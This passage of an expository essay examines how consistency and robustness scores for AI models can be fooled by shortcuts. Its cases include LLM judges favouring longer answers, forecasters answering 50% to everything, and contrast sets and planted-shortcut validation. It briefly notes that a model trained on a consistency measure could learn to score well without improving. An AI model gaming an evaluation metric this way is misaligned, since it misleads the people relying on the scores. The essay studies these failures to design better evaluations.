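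On position, consistency and paired correctness rank the seven judges in the same order, apart from a tie. Using consistency would not lead anyone to pick the wrong judge here, but the gap between the best and the worst is 16 points on consistency, compared with 34 on paired correctness. On style, the two measures rank the judges differently. GPT-4o comes third on consistency and sixth on paired correctness, and the reverse is true of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

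Swapping the answers exposes one kind of constant-answer model, a judge that always picks the first answer. It prefers a different answer after every swap, so its position consistency is zero. The style and length tests may miss such a judge. Each has one comparison per question, which suggests that they used only the original order, where the correct answer always comes first. If so, the judge would be right both times on every pair.

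A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes the swap test. GPT-4o-mini seems to have this preference. Its accuracy, averaged across the four types of planted error, was 86% on the unaltered pairs but 71% over all versions. If it did about as well on the polished pairs as on the unaltered ones, it was right on about 41% of the padded pairs, which is worse than guessing. The position figures include the padded pairs, so many of its stable wrong verdicts probably came from choosing the padded answer in both orders.

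A rewrite that happened to restore a missing condition could make a good judge lose credit, just as a faulty paraphrase could. The quality control that Li and colleagues describe for the altered versions is a check on length.

### Right for the wrong reason

A judge can still score well on paired correctness by using a shortcut that happens to agree with the answer key. One type of planted error removes cautious wording, turning a qualified statement into an absolute one. A judge that always preferred the more cautious answer would get all of these pairs right, in both orders and after padding, without knowing anything about the subject.

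A preference for length may have raised some judges' scores in the same way. Deleting a condition tends to make the flawed answer shorter, while inventing a fact tends to make it longer. GPT-4o-mini was right on 95% of the pairs with a deleted condition and 67% of those with an invented fact. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 86% and 97%. Across the seven judges, the score on deleted conditions had a rank correlation of -0.75 with the score on the length test, so the judges that padding misled most tended to do best on deleted conditions.

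Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that sensitivity to omissions is a separate ability, which overall accuracy does not predict. The result could also partly reflect the same preference for longer answers, because choosing the longer answer matches the answer key on these questions. Comparing the lengths of the original answers would help settle this.

Another check is to read the judge's reasons. Li and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to examine 700 explanations that accompanied correct verdicts. It flagged 78 of them, about one in ten, for not identifying the planted error, and a human annotator agreed on 68 of the 78. Reading explanations can reveal lucky verdicts, but a good explanation is weaker evidence that the judge reasoned correctly, because a model can write one without having used it to reach the verdict.

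### The same wrong list ten times

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gives a shorter example of stable wrong output. Three models received a table of gene statistics and had to select genes from it. Riasat compared their selections with those of DESeq2, a standard statistical program. The models received each request ten times in identical form, so stability here means agreement between runs rather than between paraphrases. The measure is the Jaccard index, the number of genes that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either:

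$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

When asked for 20 genes from a borderline group, all three models had a perfect stability of 1.00. Their agreement with DESeq2 was 1.00 for Gemini 3, 0.14 for ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) and 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. If ChatGPT's and DESeq2's lists each contained 20 genes, an agreement of 0.14 means they shared five.

Riasat also compared two wordings of a similar request. Claude's lists agreed perfectly across the wordings, while ChatGPT's had an index of 0.74 and Gemini's 0.08. Ranking the models by this score would put Claude first and Gemini last, the reverse of their ranking by agreement with DESeq2. However, one wording emphasised statistical significance and the other emphasised the size of the effect, so Gemini may have been right to change its list.

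Claude's result may be due to a technical fault, such as the table not reaching the model intact. Claude also scored zero when it only had to pick out the genes below a fixed threshold, and in another task it returned 20 names per run that were not in the table. Whatever the cause, its perfect stability did not reveal the problem.

### Moral questions without an answer key

Moral questions have no program like DESeq2 to supply a reference list. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether models notice the morally relevant features of a situation. They point out that comparing models with people is expensive, and that using a language model as the judge assumes that the judge already has the ability being tested. They therefore measure whether a model's answer stays the same when irrelevant details are added.

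Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 short cases that each involve a moral tension. A model lists the morally relevant features of a case, then does so again after the researchers add an emotional story, some irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. For every feature in one list, the researchers use embeddings to find the most similar feature in the other, then average the similarities:

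$$S(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\max_{b \in B}\cos(a,b)$$

They calculate this in both directions because the lists can differ in length.

Interpreting the scores requires knowing how similar two lists would be if they had little in common. Each model's floor was therefore the average similarity between its answers to unrelated cases, measured over 500 pairs. The floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. With the irrelevant additions, the eight main models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, all well above their floors. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored near or below the average floor of 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

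The measure could easily miss smaller changes. Suppose a model lists five features of a case and the additions make it drop one. If the other four still match at 0.90 and the dropped one has a nearest match of 0.65, the average is 0.85, within the range the study treats as stable. Most models changed the number of features they listed. Kilov and colleagues think this reflects changes in format rather than moral content, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to tell.

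They also admit that generic, template-like answers would score as perfectly invariant while showing no moral sensitivity. A model that answered every case with "harm, fairness and honesty" would score 1. Their floor, the score on unrelated cases, offers some protection because it would also be 1 for that model. The gap between score and floor is therefore more informative than the score alone. This gap was at least about 0.16 for every main model, which a single template could not produce.

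The floor does not protect against a model that chooses its template by topic. Such a model could list privacy and consent for any case set in a hospital, and honesty and loyalty for any case about a friend. The researchers took the unrelated cases from different settings and moral themes, so the model's lists for them would differ and the floor would be low. Irrelevant additions would not change the topic, so the model's invariance would be high. This is the same shortcut as judging an X-ray by the disease named in the question.

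To catch it, an evaluator could write two cases with the same setting and one morally relevant difference, such as whether a patient agreed to let a doctor share a diagnosis. The lists should then differ in a particular way, and deciding how they should differ amounts to writing part of an answer key. The similarity measure might also need replacing, because embeddings handle negation poorly.

Invariance can at best show that the answers to the altered cases are as good as the answers to the original ones. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier studies for evidence that models do well on clean cases, and recommend occasional quality checks on the same cases.

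### A different answer is not always a correct one

*SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) adds a test in which the answer should change. Its 1,412 questions are about how natural hazards affect infrastructure, such as how vulnerable a power grid is to wildfire in a given county. For each question, the system retrieves five scientific abstracts, and GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 writes an answer from them. The researchers expect similar answers when they paraphrase the question and different answers when they change the hazard or the place.

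Average similarity under paraphrase was between 0.86 and 0.89. It dropped for both models when the hazard or place changed, but less for Gemini. Shomee and colleagues suggest that Gemini gives more generic answers, which would still apply after the change.

The second test detects a model that gives everyone the same advice, but it does not check whether the new advice is right. Like the weaker of CORAL's two rewards, it rewards any change in the answer. If the system retrieved irrelevant abstracts after the input changed, or the model invented its answer, the similarity would fall further and the score would improve. A model could also keep the same advice and only replace "wildfire in San Diego" with "hurricane in Miami", which might be enough to lower the similarity.

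A good answer can also stay much the same. Backup power is sensible advice for both a hurricane and an ice storm, so less similarity is not always better.

The framework already masks terms such as "electrical grid" with placeholders before it measures whether an answer is relevant to the question. Masking the names of the hazard and place in the same way before comparing two answers would show whether they differ only in those names.

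Its specificity score comes closer to checking content, because it tests whether the retrieved abstracts support the hazards, places, dates and intensities in an answer. Shomee and colleagues state that this does not establish factual correctness. The score is an average weighted 0.6 for the hazard, 0.2 for the location and 0.1 each for timeline and intensity, and it leaves out any category the answer doesn't mention. An answer with a supported hazard and no other details therefore scores 1, while one that adds an unsupported location scores 0.75. The formula rightly penalises unsupported details, but it also allows a vague answer to get the maximum score for specificity.

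Writing a key for such answers would be difficult. When pairs of annotators checked 50 answers against the abstracts, they agreed on the location in 86% of cases but on the timeline in only 52%.

### Forecasts that events can check

Researchers can measure the consistency of a model's forecasts immediately, but they can measure accuracy only once the outcomes are known. They can then test whether consistency predicted accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did this with eight language models under different prompts.

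The inconsistency score is the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at prices set by the model's probabilities. If a model gives two rival parties a 60% chance each, and exactly one of them must win, a bettor can sell a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whoever wins, for a profit of 20 cents. The accuracy measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% for everything scores 0.25.

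The table shows six of their ten checks, where $F$ is the forecast probability. The third column, which follows from the rules, shows whether a model that always answers 50% would pass. The last two columns give the correlation across forecasters between guaranteed profit and Brier score. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | Requirement | Constant 50% | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
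|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Equal forecasts for equivalent questions | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | Passes | 0.60 | -0.36 |
| And | F(P and Q) lies within the limits set by F(P) and F(Q) | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | The same rule for three events | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |

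Agreement between paraphrases predicted accuracy moderately well on one set of questions and hardly at all on the other. The conditional checks predicted it well on both. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecast of 50% for everything passes several checks, including paraphrase and negation. By their rules, it passes seven of the ten checks and fails the last three in the table. On the news questions, those three have the highest correlations. The pattern is weaker on the questions from forecasting sites, because the "But" check has a correlation of only 0.20.

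Combining all ten checks gives correlations with the Brier score of 0.62 and 0.49, or 0.85 and 0.66 when inconsistency is measured a second way. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of this correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues also tested a limited range of forecasters and excluded those with a Brier score worse than 0.25.

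A model can pass every check without using any information about the world. Suppose it gives every basic event a 50% chance, treats unrelated events as independent and calculates the other probabilities correctly from there. For unrelated events P and Q, it gives "P and Q" 25% and "P or Q" 75%, and these satisfy all the rules. Its Brier score on the basic questions is still 0.25.

Current models look more consistent on simple checks than on demanding ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for chains such as bitcoin passing $200,000 and $220,000. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests whether bets against larger sets of related forecasts could guarantee a profit, and finds that such profits are common and often sizable. Forecasts were less coherent when the logical relationships among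 them were richer, even for models that did well on simple relationships.

### Whether more consistent forecasts are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by removing contradictions. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a consistency measure could learn to score well on it without forecasting better.

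A simple version of the adjustment shows why the gains are small. Suppose the forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to $1 + d$, and we subtract $d/2$ from each. Their combined squared error then falls by exactly

$$\frac{d^2}{2}$$

whichever outcome occurs. With forecasts of 50% and 60%, $d$ is 0.1 and the gain is 0.0025 per forecast, which is tiny beside a typical Brier score. The gain is also guaranteed only for the pair. If the forecasts are 90% and 50% and the event happens, the adjustment changes them to 70% and 30%. The squared error on the event itself rises from 0.01 to 0.09, while the error on its opposite falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

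Training a model to forecast can also improve its consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the checks by Paleka and colleagues to Qwen3-8B before and after this training. Guaranteed profit fell by 15% overall and by 33% on paraphrases, though consistency on negation got worse.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of repairing forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with access to search results. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and stricter or looser versions. Their own method trains a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group and the reasoning behind them, then revise the forecasts. The training rewards both consistency and accuracy on known outcomes. The table shows the changes from the original forecasts.

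| Method | Brier score (lower is better) | Violations among opposites and exclusive outcomes | Violations among stricter and looser versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' trained model | -9.3% | -86% | -83% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same event | -6.6% | -42% | -53% |
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | -2.8% | -100% | -100% |
| Ask an untrained model to reconcile them | +4.0% | -100% | -100% |

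The last two methods both removed every violation, but one slightly improved the forecasts' accuracy and the other reduced it. The trained model was the most accurate, although it left some contradictions. Averaging repeated forecasts gave the second-largest gain in accuracy, although it removed only about half of the violations.

The model's training also used known outcomes, so its gain doesn't show that consistency itself produced the accuracy. Most of the gain depended on the reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues removed it and gave the model only the questions and probabilities, the improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

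## Combining the checks into one robustness score

A model that forecasts 50% for everything passes the paraphrase check but fails the conditional checks. The other cases are similar, in that a shortcut passes one check but fails another. The table compares the cases. Its moral and forecasting rows describe shortcuts that a model could use, not ones that researchers observed.

| Case | Shortcut that survived | Check that exposes it | What the check needs |
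|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifiers trained to resist small changes | Probably features such as overall brightness | Small alterations that change the digit | People to relabel the images |
| Reading models | Picking an answer of the right type | A different name in the question | Edited questions and manual inspection of a sample |
| Chest X-ray models | The wording of the question | Another X-ray with the opposite right answer | Labelled X-rays |
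| MedGemma trained only for consistency | Yes to every question | Accuracy on balanced questions | An answer key |
| Models trained on their own majority votes | 0 as the answer to every problem | Accuracy | A small answer key |
| Unsupervised truth probes | A planted word | Comparison with known labels | An answer key |
| Language-model judges | A preference for longer answers | Padding the worse answer | Pairs with a known better answer |
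| Moral cases | A stock list for each topic | Two cases that differ in one relevant fact | Expert review |
| Forecasts | 50% for everything | Conditional checks, or the outcomes | Related questions, or time |

Only the conditional checks on forecasts and the test that removes the X-ray work without anyone knowing the right answers. A model can pass the conditional checks by starting from 50% for every basic event and calculating the rest correctly, and a program can pass the X-ray test by saying yes to any X-ray and no when there is none. These cases suggest that a valid consistency score needs labels, even though avoiding their expense is part of the appeal of such a score.

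### What the score has to require

One way to derive the requirements is to leave each of them out and see what goes wrong.

1. If nobody verifies the perturbations, a model that reads perfectly loses credit whenever a faulty paraphrase reverses the question.
2. If the answers don't have to be correct, a model that gives one answer to everything passes.
3. If the right answer never changes, a model that guesses from the name of the finding passes. In the earlier example, such a model was right on 90 of 100 questions in both wordings without using an X-ray.
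4. If the edit changes something other than the relevant evidence, the same guesser can pass even though the right answer changes.

The fourth requirement is easy to overlook. "Is there a pleural effusion?" and "Is the chest free of pleural effusion?" have opposite right answers. A guesser that interprets "free of" correctly also reverses its guess, so it is right on both versions in 90 of 100 pairs. This edit tests whether the model uses the question. To test whether it uses the X-ray, the evaluator has to keep the question and change the X-ray. The new X-ray should differ in the finding and in as little else as possible, so that a model cannot pass by detecting a chest drain instead.

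A single formula can combine these requirements. Let $x_i$ be an item with right answer $y_i$, let $T_1(x_i),\dots,T_K(x_i)$ be verified versions with the same right answer, and let $E(x_i)$ be an edited version with a different right answer $y_i'$. The joint score is

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)=y_i\}\;\mathbf{1}\{f(E(x_i))=y_i'\}\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{f(T_k(x_i))=y_i\}$$

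An item counts only if the model is right on every version of it. The formula does not require the answer to change when the image is removed, because a perfect reader can fail that test. Removing the image is still a quick way to find questions that a model can answer from the text.

### Five models on the same test

Suppose we test five models on items that each have three inputs: a yes/no question about an X-ray, a paraphrase of the question, and the original question with an X-ray edited to reverse the correct answer.

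The constant answerer always says yes, and the random answerer tosses a coin for each input. The third model is always wrong, so its answer always changes when the X-ray does. The phrase-sensitive reader uses the X-ray, but some combinations of wording and image mislead it. It gets 10% of inputs wrong, and its errors are independent of each other. The stable reader misreads 10% of X-rays, also independently, but never changes its answer when the wording changes. Accuracy in the table covers both the original and the edited version.

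| Model | Accuracy | Same answer to the paraphrase | Different answer to the edit | Average of the last two | Right on original and edit | Right on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answerer | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Random answerer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Always changes, always wrong | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Phrase-sensitive reader | 90% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 81% | 72.9% |
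| Stable reader | 90% | 100% | 82% | 91% | 81% | 81% |

Averaging consistency with answer change gives the constant and random answerers 50% each and ranks the model that is always wrong first. Paired correctness puts both readers far ahead of the other three, but it ignores the paraphrase, so it cannot separate the readers from each other. Requiring all three answers to be right does separate them.

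The random answerer's lead over the constant one is meaningless because its 25% is the chance level for two yes/no inputs. For three inputs, the chance level is 12.5%. Evaluators should publish the chance level next to the score.

The average fails because it leaves out accuracy. When the right answers to a pair are opposite, a model changes its answer exactly when it is right on both versions or wrong on both. If $\alpha$ is accuracy over the two versions, the share of pairs with both answers right exceeds the share with both wrong by $2\alpha - 1$. Therefore

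$$P[\text{both right}] = \frac{P[\text{answer changes}] + 2\alpha - 1}{2}$$

For the phrase-sensitive reader, this is (0.82 + 0.80)/2, or 81%. So if an evaluator reports accuracy and answer change separately on yes/no questions, anyone can calculate paired correctness from them. The formula doesn't hold when there are more than two possible answers, because a model can switch from one wrong answer to another.

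### Contrast sets

The joint score comes from work on language datasets. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) that dataset builders also make small edits to their test items, usually changing the right answer. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly. Li and colleagues apply a similar rule to judges.

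Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets. Five appear below, with the average number of inputs per set calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Model | Original test | Edited items | Whole set right | Inputs per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 2 |
| Whether a statement supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | RoBERTa | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 2 |
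| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% | 5.8 |
| Statements about two photographs (NLVR2) | LXMERT | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% | 3.1 |
| Which word a phrase belongs to (UD English) | Biaffine + ELMo | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 2 |

Models might score lower on edited items simply because those items are harder. To check, team members who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets. Their accuracy on film reviews was 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after, so extra difficulty does not explain BERT's drop of almost ten points. On Quoref, the human score fell by 6.8 points, so difficulty may explain part of the model's 15-point drop there. Most edits took one to three minutes to write, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand, but edits for the parsing task in the last row took about 15 minutes each.

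In that task, a parser decides which earlier word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words describe the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three describe the demanding. The parser averaged about 55% accuracy over both versions but got both right in only 17.3% of pairs. If it always chose one of the two plausible words, the formula above implies that it changed its choice in only about 24% of pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it favours one word in each sentence, largely regardless of what the phrase contains. Within each pair, it therefore behaves much like the constant answerer, though not across the whole test.

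Johnson and Marasović calculated how far the joint score can vary at a given accuracy. With $n$ pairs and $a$ right answers among the $2n$ inputs, the number of pairs with both answers right lies between

$$\max(0,\,a-n) \quad\text{and}\quad \lfloor a/2 \rfloor$$

A model that answers 90% of the items in 100 pairs correctly gets both halves right in 80 to 90 of the pairs. At 50% accuracy, that number can be anywhere from 0 to 50, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many pairs the model gets fully right.

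Johnson and Marasović also calculate how often a model with the same accuracy would score no higher on pairs if its correct answers were distributed at random. For the parser, the result is close to 0%. A RoBERTa model on ROPES, a reading task, has nearly the same joint score (17.6%) but an accuracy of only 40.1%, and its result is 97.8%. The parser answers more items correctly, but it rarely gets both halves of a pair right. The calculation treats every item as equally difficult, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

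### What to report beside the joint score

A joint score is safer than an average because a good result on one check can't compensate for a failure on another, but it doesn't show which check failed. A model could score 60% because rewording changes its answers or because it ignores the X-ray on 40% of the items, and these faults need different remedies. The score for each check therefore belongs beside the joint score, which is how Li and colleagues report their judges. For models that write out their reasoning, Zafar and colleagues define a further component, the share of visual claims that the model still makes after the image is removed.

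Even a profile can hide a lot if it contains only averages. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026), an audit of medical models, records whether the answer to each question is right with the correct image, with no image and with a replacement image. The answer key is the same in all three conditions, so each question has eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers.

Two models can both have 50% accuracy with the correct image, without it and with a replacement, even though changing the image affects them differently. Suppose the first model is right on the same half of the questions in all three conditions. The second is right on one half only with the correct image, and on the other half only when that image is removed or replaced. Changing the image never affects whether the first model is right, but for every question, removing or replacing the correct image changes whether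 the second model is right.

The joint score also becomes stricter as each set grows. BoolQ's 59.0% is for sets that average almost six inputs, so it is not comparable with the 77.8% for pairs of film reviews. A larger set is more likely to contain an error in the answer key, just as it is more likely to contain a faulty paraphrase under the any-paraphrase rule. A joint score therefore needs more carefully checked data than a flip rate that counts each paraphrase separately.

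All models also have to answer the same items. In the comparison by Sadanandan and Behzadan, LLaVA-Rad and MedGemma did not, because some of LLaVA-Rad's answers were unusable. Counting unusable answers as failures would avoid this. Reporting their number separately would let readers distinguish formatting problems from wrong answers.

### Testing the score with planted shortcuts

A robustness score needs its own validation. One method is to plant a shortcut in the training data and train a series of models, each on data where the shortcut predicts the right answer more reliably than in the last, then check whether the score falls as the models come to depend on the shortcut.

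In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained such a series from two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The models judged the sentiment of film reviews, and the shortcut was capitalisation, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. As the share of training reviews with the shortcut rose from 0% to 99%, accuracy on reviews without it fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma.

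Singh did not calculate consistency or joint scores for these models, but we can work out what they should be. Suppose a model relies on the capitals for a share $s$ of reviews and reads the rest perfectly. The test reviews contain the shortcut, the paraphrases keep the capitals, and the edits reverse the sentiment but keep the capitals.

| Score | Formula | No reliance | Half | Complete reliance |
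|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | $1$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of consistency and answer change | $1 - s/2$ | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Joint score | $1 - s$ | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Consistency fails this validation because it never changes. The average changes only half as much as it should. If the edits also switched the capitals to match the new sentiment, the joint score would stay at 100% too, so the validation tests the edits as well as the score.

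Singh's results suggest that such a test should include intermediate levels of shortcut reliance, because comparing only the two extremes would not show whether a score can detect moderate reliance. Llama's accuracy was 14.4 points higher with the shortcut than without it when 90% of the training reviews had the shortcut, 17.8 points higher at 95% and 51 points higher at 99%.

The share of training reviews that contain the shortcut is also a poor measure of how much a model relies on it. At a share of 99%, Llama's accuracy on reviews without the shortcut was 49.0% in the earlier series but 69.6% in a separate comparison. This may be because the separate comparison used 10,000 training reviews, of which about 100 would have lacked the shortcut, while the earlier series apparently used 2,000, of which only about 20 would have lacked it. The evaluator should therefore compare the score with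 accuracy on inputs without the shortcut, not with the share of training reviews that contain it.

A third rule is to include a shortcut that does less harm. Singh also labelled positive reviews "Speaker 1" and negative ones "Speaker 2". A probe could read the speaker label from the models' internal states almost perfectly, yet Gemma still scored 84.2% without the label at 99%. If a robustness score fell as far here as for capitals, it would be measuring whether the model represents a shortcut, not how much the shortcut affects its answers.

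Singh proposes his own score, the similarity between the internal directions for sentiment and the shortcut. It was near zero for the speaker labels in the separate comparison, as it should be. But for capitals it was higher for Llama (0.28) than for Gemma (0.23), even though Llama lost less accuracy without the shortcut (30.2 points against 37.4). The score may therefore be more useful for following one model through training than for ranking different models.

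These results need replication. Training against this similarity raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases with capitals or word overlap (a third shortcut), and lowered it by exactly 0.2 points in both cases with speaker labels. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

### Predicting the damage in pathology models

In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) used planted shortcuts to test whether a score could predict harm. They studied 20 models that convert tissue images into lists of numbers, which a simple classifier can then use for diagnosis. The shortcut was the medical centre that supplied the image, since centres stain and scan tissue differently.

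For each image, their score compares two average distances. One, $d_{SO}$, is the distance to the five nearest images with the same biology from another centre. The other, $d_{OS}$, is the distance to the five nearest with different biology from the same centre. The margin is

$$\frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

A positive margin means that biology matters more than the centre in determining which images the model treats as similar.

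The researchers then trained classifiers on data in which the link between centre and diagnosis increased from none to complete. They kept the size of the training set and the totals for each centre and diagnosis fixed, so only the link changed. Models with a higher median margin lost less accuracy on balanced test data, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The correlations were lower at centres absent from training, at 0.64 to 0.85, as expected if unfamiliar images cause additional errors.

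This validation differs from checking whether a score falls. Grisi and colleagues calculated the margin before planting the link, so it shows which models are vulnerable but doesn't measure how much a finished classifier uses the shortcut. A simpler measure, how accurately a classifier can identify the centre, ranks the models in almost the same way. Its rank correlation with the median margin was -0.94 on the main dataset.

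The margin's main advantage is that it can be calculated for every image. An older index based on counting neighbours could use only 10% to 46% of the images in this dataset, depending on the model. The models Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median margin of 0.20, but the margin was zero or negative for 12.9% of images with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH.

Grisi and colleagues also show why the evaluator should measure damage relative to chance. On a two-way choice, a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79.2% are both relative drops of about 17%. But the first removes all of the classifier's advantage over guessing, while the second removes about 35% of it.

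Both studies relied on knowing the shortcut. Success with capitals or medical centres is good evidence that a score can detect similar shortcuts, but an unknown shortcut may be of a different kind.

### If consistency simply follows accuracy

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that a separate robustness score is worth measuring. They ran nine models on 100 items from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations that varied the wording, the examples in the prompt, the randomness of the output and other details. An item counted as consistent only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDb, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, consistency was 81% to 94%, far above the 33% to 54% expected if errors fell at random. They conclude that robustness emerges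 as models master a task, that measuring it may deserve less emphasis, and that models are already reliable enough to deploy on some older tasks.

The correlation is strong, but it cannot distinguish competence from a shortcut that raises both measures. Imagine a group of models that never use the relevant evidence. Each applies a shortcut to a share $s$ of yes/no questions, where it is right 95% of the time and never changes its answer, and guesses at random on the rest. Random guesses almost never agree 24 times, so

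$$\text{accuracy} = 0.5 + 0.45\,s, \qquad \text{consistency} \approx s$$

These models lie on a straight line, so accuracy explains all the variation in consistency. Real models showed a similar pattern on PadChest. The released LLaVA-Rad had the highest accuracy and the lowest flip rate of the five configurations, but its answers almost never changed without the X-ray.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only changes that preserve meaning. Two of their datasets, IMDb and BoolQ, also have contrast sets, on which the older models Gardner and colleagues tested did markedly worse than on the original tests. A model can therefore score well on the original tests and still miss changes that alter the correct answer, though this does not show that the nine newer models use shortcuts. Running those models on edited items would help settle whether they do. The edits should be new, because the published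 contrast sets have been available since 2020 and may be in the models' training data.

The 92.4% is also less useful for choosing between models than it sounds. The datasets range from film reviews to graduate-level science, so much of the variation probably comes from differences in task difficulty. Within one dataset, models with similar accuracy can differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b had a consistency of 78% and gpt-oss-20b had 56%, though their accuracy was within one point.

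The study does support the more limited conclusion that if consistency mostly follows accuracy, an evaluator who already knows a model's accuracy learns less from a high consistency score than they might expect. This makes it more important to test the model with edits that change the right answer.

### When the edit gives the answer away

A joint score can create new shortcuts because edits often leave traces. Suppose an image generator leaves a faint blur when it removes effusions from X-rays. If every edit removes a finding, a model can learn to answer "no" whenever it detects the blur. This rule stops working if the edits add findings to some images and remove them from others.

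A slightly more complex rule can still score well on paired correctness. The model guesses from the name of the finding and reverses its guess whenever it detects the blur. If it is right for 90 of 100 original X-rays, it is also right for the edited versions of those 90, whether the edits add or remove the finding. Its paired correctness is then 90%, even though it never checks the X-rays for an effusion.

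A sham edit exposes this rule. The evaluator runs the generator over the same part of the X-ray but leaves the finding unchanged, so the blur appears and the right answer stays the same. The model reverses its guess and gets these 90 wrong. It was already wrong on the other ten originals, so its joint score falls to zero. The formula needs no new term, because the sham edit is another meaning-preserving version $T_k(x_i)$. The edit still needs the same verification as a paraphrase, because the generator may alter an effusion it was supposed to leave alone.

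Training on the edits makes the problem worse. Gardner and colleagues withheld their contrast sets from training for this reason, warning that models could learn additional simple rules from them. Chen, Ji and Evans used antonym replacements both in their balanced training and in testing it, so some of the improvement may come from recognising that kind of replacement. Testing on a kind of edit absent from training, such as a rewritten clause, would show how much of the improvement carries over.
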